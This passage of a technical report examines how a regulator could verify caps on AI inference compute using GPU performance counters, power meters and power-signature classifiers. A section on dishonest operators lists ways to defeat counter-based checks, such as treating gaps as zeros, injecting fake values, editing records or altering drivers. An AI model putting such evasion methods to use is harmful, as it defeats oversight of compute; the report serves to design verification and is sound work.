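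The clock reading is less precise than the busy share because the chip averages the busy share over the whole interval between readings but gives the clock speed only at the instant of the reading. On an H100 under steady load, the clock speed varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 million cycles per second. To measure the resulting error, the team recorded a GB200 every second for 50 minutes and then discarded most of the clock readings. Even with one reading every 30 seconds, the average OFU stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the full record's average of about 55%. The error from clock sampling is therefore negligible over periods of several minutes or more.

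A verifier may not need the clock speed at all. NVIDIA's catalogue includes running totals of all cycles and of cycles in which the matrix units were busy. A verifier could read the second total at the start and end of an hour and multiply the difference by the operations per cycle. In the worked example above, each processor block would have about 2.3 trillion busy cycles in an hour, which comes to 1.2 × 10^18 operations for the chip. Pedersen and colleagues did not test these totals, so the method needs a trial before a regulator relies on it.

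OFU leaves out all computation outside the matrix units. This is a tiny share of the total in training, but it could be larger in inference, because software sometimes runs the small multiplications needed to write an answer on the chip's general-purpose units, as Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *TokenJoule*, a study of the energy that language models use. These units can add about 7% to an H100's 16-bit rating. That is little when the chip runs at full speed, but it is almost as much computation as the matrix units do when they write answers for a few users. DCGM also has counters for the general-purpose units, and a verifier of inference should collect them.

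### Inference

All of the production tests cover training. The formula isn't specific to training, but no published work appears to compare OFU with a known rate in a live inference service. The nearest evidence comes from two laboratory studies that used Nsight Compute.

Siavashi and colleagues ran four language models on an H100 NVL and recorded a closely related counter during the main matrix multiplications. The counter averaged 92% of the chip's maximum when the models processed new prompts, and 7.9% when they generated answers for one to eight users at a time.

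Most of that 7.9% was padding. The H100's 16-bit matrix instruction always processes 64 rows of numbers, and when a model generates text, each row corresponds to one user's next token. With a single user, 63 of the 64 rows are zeros. In one multiplication from an 8-billion-parameter model, the counter reading corresponded to about 58 TFLOP/s, of which 0.9 contributed to the answer. The reading is 64 times the useful work for one user, eight times for eight users, and twice for 32.

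Karfakis and colleagues found the same factor of 64 on an A100. They wrote a program that predicts what a chip will execute, including padding, and compared its predictions with the counters in 151 runs on A100s and H100s, which included processing prompts, generating answers and training. The predictions were off by an average of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100 across matrix operations and three kinds of memory traffic. This is fairly good evidence that the counters record what the chip executes during inference too.

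The choice between executed operations and model operations therefore matters far more for inference than for training. If a cap counts executed operations, an operator serving a few users at a time uses up its allowance multiplying zeros. A cap on model operations avoids this, but the verifier then has to correct the reading for the number of users each chip served at once, and only the operator's software records that number.

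Large services can reduce padding by writing answers for more users at once, and 64 users fill the rows. But Siavashi and colleagues consider groups of 25 or more rare in production, because larger groups make each user wait longer. Many current models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. One model in the study uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so writing 64 answers at once would send each expert only four tokens on average. Padding could therefore remain substantial even in a busy service.

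The same absolute error is also a larger share of the reading when utilization is low. An error of one percentage point is about 2% of the reading when OFU is 55%, but 12.5% when OFU is 8%.

### Chips from Google, AMD and others

On TPUs, the accelerators Google designs for itself, the profiler in XLA records a different kind of figure, the number of model operations in each step it traces. XLA is Google's software for translating models into chip instructions. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, adds up the operation counts and divides the total by the time the steps took and by the chips' combined rated speed.

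A regulator should not treat the result as equivalent to OFU. The result counts model operations, so it presumably excludes padding. The calculation also divides by the time the chips spent on the recorded steps, which leaves out idle time. To check a cap on average throughput, the verifier would have to divide by the whole period instead.

The standard utilization figure is worthless for AMD's chips, as the MI210 example showed. The same approach should work with a counter for AMD's matrix units, but Pedersen and colleagues tested only NVIDIA hardware and believe theirs is the first systematic study of its kind. Before a regulator could accept counter readings from another maker's chips, that maker would have to define the counter, and someone would have to repeat the tests with known matrix multiplications.

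### What a dishonest operator could do

A reading passes through several layers of software before it reaches the verifier, and the operator controls all of them. The chip counts the cycles, the driver fetches the count, DCGM turns it into a percentage, and the operator's monitoring system stores it. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, a guide to its Run:ai software for managing shared clusters, these metrics are off by default. The operator has to enable them and route them through its own monitoring system.

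Some ways of lowering the figure require no special skill. DCGM can't collect these counters while an engineer is using NVIDIA's other profiling tools, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's collection during that time, which leaves blank values. An operator can therefore have gaps in its records for a legitimate reason, but if its report treats the blanks as zeros, the average falls. DCGM can also return false zeros when a user requests too many counters at a high sampling rate, because the chip can't collect some of them at the same time. A sensible rule would be to request only the counters needed for the calculation and to count every missing interval as if the chip had been fully busy.

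Falsifying the readings takes more effort but is well within an operator's abilities. According to NVIDIA's catalogue, one of DCGM's test commands accepts made-up values for certain fields. An operator could also edit the stored records, or modify the driver so that every reading is 30% too low. NVIDIA's documentation describes no signature on the readings that would expose such a change.

The verifier can prevent some of this tampering by collecting the readings itself. NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains that drivers from version R610 onward can let a single user account read the counters without administrator rights. An inspector could have such an account on every server and run a separate copy of DCGM. This protects against edited records but not against a modified driver.

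The inspector could test the driver by running a load of known size and checking that the counters match. NVIDIA supplies a program that generates such a load, and the A100 example above came from it. But the operator could write a driver that gives true readings only while the test program is running. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects running software from the machine's owner, but it currently can't help here because it turns these counters off.

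Counter readings are good evidence when the operator is honest, and they make careless or improvised cheating difficult. But if an operator is willing to rewrite its own software, the readings alone can't establish whether it is cheating. The verifier also needs evidence that the operator doesn't control.

### What counters reveal about models and customers

Counters can reveal more than the amount of computing. In 2018, *Rendered Insecure* described how a program could infer details of a neural network that another program was running on the same chip. NVIDIA then limited counter access to administrators, a restriction it says has applied on Linux since driver version 418.43. This protects customers on shared machines from one another, and a verifier with access to the same data would also need limits on its access.

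The risk depends on how much detail the verifier collects. McDougall and colleagues treat the order in which a chip runs its kernels as a fingerprint of the application. A verifier who received kernel names along with the readings could learn which models an operator was running, and perhaps when it introduced a new one.

Penrose is a system that collects counters from many chips without revealing the readings of any one chip. Each computer encrypts its readings in a form that an intermediary can add up but not read, and the chip maker decrypts only the combined result. In a simulation with 100,000 GPUs, a single server costing about $6,000 a year was enough, and applications slowed by an average of 0.045%.

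A verifier could use the same encryption to learn a data center's total without seeing readings from individual chips, but the system would have to identify which operator the total belongs to, and Penrose hides who sent each reading. The system would also need protection against participants who send false data, because Penrose guards against servers that try to learn too much but not against false readings.

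Checking a cap requires little detail, even without encryption. The calculation uses the clock speed and the share of time the matrix units are busy, which DCGM can collect every 30 seconds and the operator can combine into hourly totals. These totals show how busy a service is, and possibly whether it mostly reads prompts or writes answers, since the two produce different readings. They contain none of the customers' text and very little about a model's design. The operator can keep the kernel names and second-by-second readings on its premises, where an inspector can ask for them if the totals look wrong.

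## Estimating operations from electricity use

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, and a verifier can measure that energy with its own meter on the machine's power cable. The reading doesn't pass through the operator's drivers or monitoring software, so the operator can't alter it there, as it could with performance counters. Converting the reading into a number of operations is harder, because the energy per operation can vary more than twentyfold on a single chip and a meter doesn't show why.

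### The equation

The conversion starts from a simple relationship:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

Overhead is the power a machine draws whether or not it is computing, such as power lost to leakage in idle circuits and power for its fans. The usual unit for the energy of one operation is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. A trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each use one watt. A chip that performs 200 trillion operations per second at 1.5 pJ each therefore uses 300 W for computing, and with 80 W of overhead it draws 380 W. To estimate operations per second from the metered power, the verifier subtracts the overhead and divides the remainder by the energy per operation.

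Electricity use gives an estimate of all executed operations, including padding and discarded work, because these use energy too. To make this estimate, the verifier has to know the overhead and the energy per operation, neither of which is a fixed property of the chip.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of both on NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. It is the main evidence on how much a regulator can establish from a power reading.

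### What changes the energy per operation

Chips use energy when their circuits switch between 0 and 1. Kimpson and colleagues express the energy per operation as a product:

energy per operation = share of circuits that switch × capacitance per operation × voltage²

Capacitance here measures how much charge it takes to switch the circuits behind one operation. Clock speed doesn't appear, because a faster clock raises the number of operations and the energy used in the same proportion. It matters indirectly, since chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster.

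To see how much each factor matters, the team ran matrix multiplications with an exactly known number of operations. They tried 60 combinations of five number formats, two patterns of memory use and six kinds of data. The number format mattered most. With everything else held constant, the most energy-intensive format, 32-bit floating point, used about 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least, 8-bit integers.

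The range may be wider on newer chips, which also support 4-bit formats. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that an NVIDIA Blackwell chip drew about 46 W in a test with 8-bit numbers and under 17 W with 4-bit numbers. These figures are consistent with a wider range, but they measure power, so they don't directly give the energy per operation.

The energy per operation also depends on the values being multiplied, because varied numbers flip more bits than zeros do. In the A100 tests, this changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. An earlier study by Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that power on an A100 could differ by up to 67% for the same multiplication with different numbers. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable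 MoE Training* (2026), which reviews this evidence, the run that drew more power was also about 4% slower, so the gap in energy per operation was roughly 74%. In a live service, the values come from the model's parameters and the customers' text, which a verifier usually shouldn't see.

Memory traffic changed the result by only 4% because large matrix multiplications do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they fetch. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work that spends most of its time waiting for memory.

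They could not test the effect of voltage because they could not fix the clock speed on the computing cluster they used. They estimate that voltage changes energy use by a factor of about 1.5, on the basis that voltage varies by roughly 10% in either direction and energy rises with the square of voltage.

### From watts to operations per second

The A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, and between 0.786 and 19.5 pJ across all the formats tested. Kimpson and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing a busy chip's total energy by its operations, so they already include idle draw, and the verifier should not subtract it separately.

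Suppose an A100 averages 350 W over an hour of heavy arithmetic. The table shows what this implies.

| What the verifier knows | Energy per operation (pJ) | Implied rate (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| The chip used 16-bit floating point | 1.10–2.19 | 160–318 |
| The format is unknown | 0.786–19.5 | 18–445 |

The A100's rated peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion operations per second, so even a verifier who knows the format can tell from the reading only that the chip was running between half speed and full speed. When the format is unknown, the highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. The top of each range is also an extrapolation, because the team's test programs reached only 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 308 trillion in 8-bit.

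When a chip is lightly loaded, overhead makes up much of the reading, so the verifier has to treat it separately. An idle A100's draw ranged from 63 W, when the chip was cold with no program loaded, to 96 W, immediately after a heavy job. After the job, it settled to about 77 W over the next few readings.

Chips in a real service can use much of their energy while idle. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) cites measurements of large online services in which chips used 7–65% of their energy while ready for work but not doing any. A verifier who counted that idle energy as computing would overestimate the number of operations.

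Low power readings are more informative than high ones. Kimpson and colleagues also measured the energy each additional operation takes on a chip that is already switched on, and the lowest figure was 0.51 pJ, for 8-bit integers. A chip that averages 150 W has at most about 90 W left for computing after the lowest plausible overhead of 60 W. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough for 177 trillion operations per second, much lower than the ceiling from a chip count, which is the rated 8-bit peak of 624 trillion. At 350 W, the same calculation gives 569 trillion, only slightly below the rated peak.

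### Writing answers takes more energy per operation

The A100 figures come from arithmetic-heavy work, which resembles training or processing prompts. When a model generates answers, the chip constantly fetches data, which uses power but adds few operations.

Enskat and Wiesner also recorded power during the training runs that showed how misleading "GPU utilization" can be. When their A100 processed 128 texts at once, it averaged 28.1% of its rated speed and drew 307 W. With one text at a time, it averaged 0.4% of its rated speed but drew 189 W. Throughput fell about seventyfold while power fell by less than 40%, so each operation took roughly 43 times as much energy. These figures count model operations. Enskat and Wiesner expect the relationship between power and utilization to be even weaker when models write answers than in training.

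A verifier who applied the 16-bit range to the 189 W reading would estimate that the chip was performing 86 to 172 trillion operations per second, when it was actually performing around one trillion. An honest operator whose workload is mostly generating answers could therefore appear to exceed a cap while being far below it.

Two services could also use the same amount of energy but perform very different numbers of operations, depending on their mix of reading and writing. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that a chip draws high power for a short time while it reads a prompt, then lower power for much longer while it writes the answer. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that writing accounted for nearly all the energy in its tests, with each additional answer token taking about 1.72 joules. But reading may account for most of the operations, because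 prompts are often much longer than answers and each token requires roughly the same number of operations whether the chip is reading or writing it.

One solution is to estimate the energy used for arithmetic and for fetching data separately. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) does this for each request, with correction factors fitted to earlier measurements. To work backwards from energy to operations, a verifier would need to know how much data the chip fetched, and that figure comes from counters the operator controls.

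### Chip, server, rack and building

The closer a meter is to the chip, the less of its reading comes from other equipment. But the sensors on the chip's own board send their readings through the operator's software, so the added precision comes with less independence from the operator.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in power sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA chips. Comparisons with an external meter showed that the error was proportional, usually within 5% of the reading, or up to 35 W for a chip drawing 700 W. NVIDIA's documentation gave a fixed accuracy of plus or minus 5 W. Each sensor consistently read high or low, so a verifier could measure its error once and correct for it. Across thousands of chips the errors should partly cancel, though Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed.

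The A100's sensor also misses three quarters of the time, because each reading averages over 25 milliseconds and a new one arrives only every 100 milliseconds. The H100's instantaneous reading has the same gap, but its default reading averages over a second. For a test load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, repeated estimates of energy on an A100 varied with a standard deviation of up to 30%. Yang and colleagues reduced this to below 5% by shifting the timing of the load. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external meter, notes that researchers often make their test programs much longer to get enough readings. These gaps matter much less for a cap averaged over an hour, unless the load keeps repeating in step with the sensor.

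NVIDIA chips also keep a running total of the energy they have used. An auditor could read it at the start and end of an hour and take the difference. But NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this total on the A100, and Kimpson and colleagues found no documentation of whether it has the same gaps.

Servers have their own power sensors, which *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) read once a second alongside the chips' running totals. After the study subtracted the accelerators, ordinary processors and memory, the remainder included fans, storage and losses in power conversion. Enskat and Wiesner compared external readings with chip readings on two machines and found a nearly constant difference while the load was steady. A verifier could measure this difference once for each type of server and subtract it.

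The verifier can get an independent reading by putting a meter on the server's power supplies. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes this setup on a server with four H100s. The laboratory meter was accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its range, and it sampled power every 100 milliseconds. Such a meter is far more precise than the chips' own sensors, but putting one on every server in a large data center would be expensive.

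Meters built into a rack's power strip can measure several servers at once. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a tool for measuring the energy of inference, can take whole-server power from such a strip or from the server's own sensors and record it alongside the chip readings. It found that GPUs typically account for over 60% of a server's power. That figure is too imprecise for an audit, so the verifier would have to measure the GPU share for the servers being audited.

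A single meter on the building's main supply is the cheapest to install, but it also measures cooling, lighting and computers that aren't running AI. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) put computing equipment at up to 90% of a site's load. If a site draws 100 MW and 90 MW goes to computing equipment, accelerators receive 54 MW if their share of that is 60%, and 67.5 MW, a quarter more, if it is 75%. A verifier who doesn't know the share would have this uncertainty in the estimate of operations, in addition to any uncertainty about energy per operation.

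Power use has to be measured with a meter because equipment can draw less than its rated power. Vercellino and colleagues cite tests of H100 servers in which power peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. They also note that operators of data centers that rent space to several companies often can't see how much power each rack or server uses, so a verifier might have to install meters at that level.

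A large site could sensibly meter every rack that holds accelerators and fit precise meters to a random sample of the servers in those racks. The sample would show how much of a rack's power reaches the chips, and the building's total would show whether there was any large load outside the metered racks.

### How well power and utilization match when the operator cooperates

If the operator gives accurate details of the workload, power and utilization correspond fairly well. Enskat and Wiesner fitted a straight line relating utilization to power on each of six chips. The average error in predicted power ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of number format and how many texts were processed at once, the error fell to about 1%, close to the variation between repeated runs.

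These errors are for predicting power from utilization. A verifier has to estimate utilization from power, which makes the relative errors larger. On the A100, each percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 W, and the average error was 11%. At 307 W, an 11% error is about 34 W, or 7.5 points of utilization, which is more than a quarter of the 28.1% that the chip achieved. With the more detailed fit, the error would be less than one point, but the verifier would need to know the number format and how many texts the chip processed at once, which only the operator can supply.

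Predictions of power during inference can also be accurate. Fadel Argerich and colleagues built a system that predicts power using only published specifications of the chip and the model. They tested it on 42 models and eight types of NVIDIA server chip, each time predicting the power of a chip type left out of the training data. The median error was at most 3.4% when the chips worked through a large batch of requests, and at most 13.5% when requests arrived irregularly, as they do in a live service. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) predicted the energy of individual inference steps to within 5.6% on average, using an energy model calibrated separately for each combination of language model and hardware setup.

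These systems predict power from a known workload. They can help a verifier check whether a declared workload is consistent with the metered power, but they don't rule out other workloads that would also match.

Estimates of utilization from power also depend on the shape of the curve relating the two. Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations*, assume that power rises quickly at low utilization and then flattens. In their model of the A100, power above idle is proportional to utilization raised to an exponent of 0.7, up to a maximum of 400 W at 45% utilization. They chose the exponent by judgment and did not check the model against measured power. At 250 W, their curve implies about 17% utilization, while a straight line between the same end points implies 22.5%. To choose a curve, a regulator would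 have to measure real inference on each type of chip.

Researchers have estimated operations directly from power in a few small experiments. They used one or two small or older chips running sample training jobs, and typical errors were between 5% and 15% after calibration. Errors grew when they ran jobs designed to distort the estimate, and the worst estimate was about 40% too low. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a large inference service.

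### What a power reading cannot rule out

An operator that breaks a cap may also lie about its workload, so Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared work could run on a chip without being detectable from its power reading.

In their setup, the operator declares a number of operations and the verifier compares it with the energy used. The verifier objects only if the total is higher than the declared work could explain. Since the same declared work might take 1.10 or 2.19 pJ per operation, the verifier has to accept a wide range of totals. This leads to a limit on what the reading can exclude:

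undeclared operations ≤ (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest possible energy per undeclared operation

The undeclared work must also fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free. The bound is the smaller of the two limits. Kimpson and colleagues express this bound as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format and report the worst case over all levels of declared use.

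With 16-bit declared work, the worst case is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, or about 362 trillion operations per second on an A100. This happens when the declared work uses 42% of that capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. An uncertainty of 1.09 pJ in each of those operations comes to 143 W, and uncertainty about overhead adds 41 W. The total of 184 W is enough to run about 361 trillion operations per second at 0.51 pJ each, which matches the bound apart from rounding. The bound can exceed the 16-bit capacity because the A100's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic is twice its speed in 16-bit.

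The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the worst value of every unknown at once, a combination that may not occur in any real workload. To find out how much of the gap is real, the team ran pairs of jobs on another A100. The two jobs in each pair used almost the same energy, but one included undeclared work. Undeclared work of up to 0.41 times capacity, about 128 trillion operations per second, passed the energy test. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

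The problem is serious for inference, where declared use is often low. At 16% declared use, the formula gives a bound of about 0.60, nearly four times the declared work. This bound assumes that the declared work is arithmetic-heavy, but the energy per operation is less certain when a model writes answers, so the real bound is probably looser.

### What the verifier would need to know

The bound falls as the verifier learns more. In the table, each row adds a condition to those above it.

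| What the verifier can rely on | Undeclared work not ruled out (share of capacity) | Per A100 (trillion operations per second) | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate meter, and proof that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | 362 | Only with a separate check of the declared work |
| The energy the declared work takes, from running it again | 0.34 | 106 | No, because the original run's clock speed is unknown |
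| Any undeclared work resembles the language-model computation in the tests | 0.071 | 22 | Only as an assumption |
| The chip stayed loaded throughout | 0.059 | 18 | Only as an assumption |

Even the starting figure of 1.16 requires the verifier to have confirmed that the operator performed the declared operations and used the declared number format. A power reading can't establish either.

If the verifier repeats the declared work on trusted hardware, it can measure the energy instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Because no two machines are identical, Kimpson and colleagues assume a remaining uncertainty of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a bound of 0.34. Their measurements on three more A100s differed by only 2–3%, which supports the assumption for chips of the same model. They suggest the uncertainty could be 0.2 pJ if the verifier's hardware came from a different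 manufacturer, which would raise the bound to about 0.54.

The repeat must also match the original run's clock speed and memory use. If the clock speed is unknown, so is the voltage, and the bound goes back up to about 1, so re-execution achieves almost nothing. The chip could sign a record of its clock speed, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's signal. Kimpson and colleagues judge that no verifier can use any of these methods yet.

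The bound is tighter if we know what kind of work is undeclared. The figure of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work, so the team also measured a layer from a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, running in 8-bit form on real text. In two configurations, each additional operation took at least 2.53 pJ, about five times as much. If any undeclared work is of this kind, the bound falls to 0.071. This is a reasonable assumption for a cap on inference, since the work that matters is running AI models. But two configurations of one layer don't establish a minimum for every model, and a model that used less energy per operation would loosen the bound.

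If we know the chip was working throughout the measurement, its overhead can't be that of a cold, empty chip, so we can leave out the coldest idle readings. This narrows the uncertainty in overhead from 41 W to 31 W and lowers the bound to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of this figure. A trustworthy direct measurement of overhead would lower the bound to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a case in which the verifier knows that any undeclared work used 16-bit numbers. The starting bound then falls from 1.16 to 0.66, and the bound with re-execution falls from 0.34 to 0.23. They argue that this assumption is realistic when someone is secretly training a leading model, because training with 8-bit integers isn't practical. A verifier of inference can't assume this, because operators can run finished models with 8-bit numbers.

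### Other chips and whole buildings

All these numbers come from a single model of chip, so a regulator can't apply them to another. Based on rated power and speed, an A100 uses about 1.28 pJ per 16-bit operation (400 W for 312 trillion operations per second), while an H100 uses about 0.71 pJ (700 W for 989 trillion). A regulator who used the A100's figure for an H100 would underestimate its operations by about 45%. Someone would have to repeat the measurements for each model of chip, preferably with control over the clock speed.

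Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy measurements from the chip itself, because they were studying it and had no reason to distrust its readings. A verifier's external meter would include power-conversion losses and perhaps cooling, which would make the overhead less certain and the bound looser.

No such bound exists for a whole building. The operator decides how to divide work among number formats and thousands of chips, so the verifier can't just multiply the figure for one A100 by the number of chips. Shared cooling and power equipment add more uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues leave this problem open, though a cap on large AI services would require solving it.

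The bound uses only the total energy over a period, so more detailed power readings might improve the estimate. Chips can't change their power draw in arbitrary ways, so the rise and fall of power may rule out some explanations. It may also help identify the type of work.

### What power readings reveal

A building's hourly energy total shows how busy the site is, but it contains no customer text and reveals almost nothing about the models running there. Vercellino and colleagues note that large cloud companies rarely disclose such figures because they consider them sensitive business information.

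Detailed power readings carry more risk because they could reveal a model's design. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the design of a neural network from a chip's magnetic emissions or power readings. A verifier who kept readings from every chip ten times a second would hold this kind of data. As with performance counters, the verifier normally needs only hourly totals, so the detailed readings could stay on site in sealed equipment.

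## Telling inference apart from training and other work

A counter or a power meter gives the total computation on a set of chips, but a cap on inference applies to only part of it. The same accelerators can serve users in the afternoon and train a model overnight, and developers also run experiments on them. Suppose a company's chips average 1.8 × 10^20 operations per second, with 1.1 × 10^20 going to training and the rest to inference. The total is over Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, but inference is only 7 × 10^19. A verifier who has only the total can't tell this company from one that runs only inference.

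### Totals, labels or classification

The simplest rule caps all the computation the chips do. The verifier then doesn't have to classify the work, and the operator gains nothing by mislabelling it. But the rule penalises companies that train their own models. Even if the cap covers only inference, the total is worth measuring first, because an operator whose total is below the cap can't have exceeded it.

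A regulator could instead require operators to dedicate each cluster to one purpose and label it. The verifier would meter the serving clusters and check that the training clusters serve no users. This would give operators less flexibility. Tencent, for example, filled the gaps between user requests with non-urgent jobs for about a third of the time, which strict labels would forbid. Some training methods are also hard to label. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems in which one group of machines updates a model while another generates the text it learns from. The second group does the same kind of work as a serving cluster, so the regulator would have to decide which label it gets.

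The verifier could also classify the work from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers using these signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari considers this method ready for use with cooperative cloud companies, but notes that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Researchers have since published such rates, based on readings from meters that the operator doesn't control.

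### Why training has a rhythm

In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of text, work out how each parameter should change, and update the parameters. A large run divides this work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange and combine their results before the update. They all compute at once and then all wait for the exchange to finish, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second, dropping by around 30% during the exchange.

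Power also fluctuates during serving, but without the steady frequency seen in training, because requests arrive whenever users send them and the serving software adds and removes requests at every step.

Each chip also draws less power during the update than during the heavy arithmetic before it, because memory speed limits the update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

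The probe sampled ten million times per second, but accuracy barely changed when the team kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough. The verifier would still need physical access to every chip it checked.

### Detecting training from a site's power

One meter on a whole site would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated data because they had no recordings from a real facility. In each simulation, one large job, either training or inference, takes 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to tell which type the large job is.

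A real training rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency loses it. The detector cuts a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces. In each piece, it measures how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the typical level, which gives that frequency's contrast. It then searches for the path through the pieces with the highest score:

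score = (total contrast along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

A drifting rhythm scores high because a slowly changing path can follow it, while random fluctuations score low because no such path can. The team set the alarm threshold so that 1% of records without the large training run would score above it.

When the operator trained openly, the detector detected the training in at least 96% of records, even with the strongest drift tested. A fixed-frequency test detected it in 98% of records with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

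The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Using a full second for each reading had a similar effect, because it averages out a cycle that lasts about a second. The hourly energy totals that a verifier might use to estimate operations are therefore useless for this purpose.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for constant monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute records, so a site with no large training run would set off about three alarms a day. The team therefore also combined each day's records into a single verdict, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In the hardest case they tested, where the operator tried to hide the training, this method caught 87% of runs within a day.

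These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with a real service. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, false alarms will be more common. Some honest inference is probably regular. They warn that a cycle like that of training may appear on servers that only read prompts under steady demand, and on servers that test a model on a large batch of questions.

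The detector is also meant to catch training at a site that claims to do inference, whereas an operator under an inference cap has a reason to describe its inference as training. A rhythm in the site's power use shows that some training is running, but the site could be running inference too.

The absence of a rhythm is more useful. Openly run training went undetected in at most 4% of the simulated records, so the verifier has good reason to investigate if a declared training cluster shows no rhythm for hours. The explanation could be innocent, since some training runs have slower cycles or don't synchronize their chips.

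A limit on training would also discourage operators from falsely labeling inference as training. An operator that declared 10^20 FLOP/s of inference as one training run would reach Aguirre's separate training limit of 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

### Checking a declared workload

A detector can also learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single H200 with a current probe on its power supply. The declared work was writing text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The 23.4 hours of recordings covered a small model of 168 million parameters both doing the declared work and being trained. The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work.

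The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training. Kimpson also ran it continuously, with an alarm raised whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 bursts of training mixed into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

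The chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of those 8.8 hours, so the false-alarm figure is weak evidence about busy chips. There were no false alarms in the 29 minutes when the chip was writing text, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of about six per hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. A verifier would need a much lower rate or could monitor only a sample of chips.

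An alarm means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which isn't necessarily training. Ordinary non-AI programs kept the alarm on almost constantly. The absence of an alarm is evidence that the chip is doing just the declared kinds of work, but only if the detector learned from complete recordings of them. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. When the recordings came from a few minutes on one day, the detector flagged 29% of the text generation on other days.

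A less obvious failure occurred in another test, where Kimpson used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the data the detector learned from. The detector then missed all 188 bursts and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the alarm works. Kimpson did not test how many recordings this would take for a large service, which runs many models under changing demand.

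To enforce an inference cap, the verifier would reverse the method by recording the declared training and flagging anything else that runs on those chips. Kimpson did not test this either.

Probes on individual chips also put privacy at risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which such signals revealed a model's design, its parameters and, in some cases, users' text. A site meter should reveal much less, because it takes only two readings a second and measures thousands of chips together.

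### Attribution is not counting

None of these detectors measures how much computing is done. Both studies of supply current use features that don't depend on the strength of the signal, and the site-level detector compares each frequency only with the others in the same 16 seconds. The verifier still needs counters, or a much rougher estimate from power, to count operations. Classification only helps the verifier decide which of those operations fall under the cap.

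Misclassifying a small share of a chip's time can also cause a large error in the count of operations. Suppose a serving chip spends 10% of its time reading prompts and the rest writing answers, and its matrix units are 90% busy while reading and 8% busy while writing. These rates are close to those that Siavashi and colleagues measured on an H100. Reading then accounts for 56% of the operations. A classifier that mistook reading for training would misclassify only 10% of the chip's time, but would remove more than half of its operations from the inference count.

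A classifier can mistake prompt reading for training. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on recordings of prompt reading. One labelled 2.4% of the windows as training, and the other labelled all of them that way.

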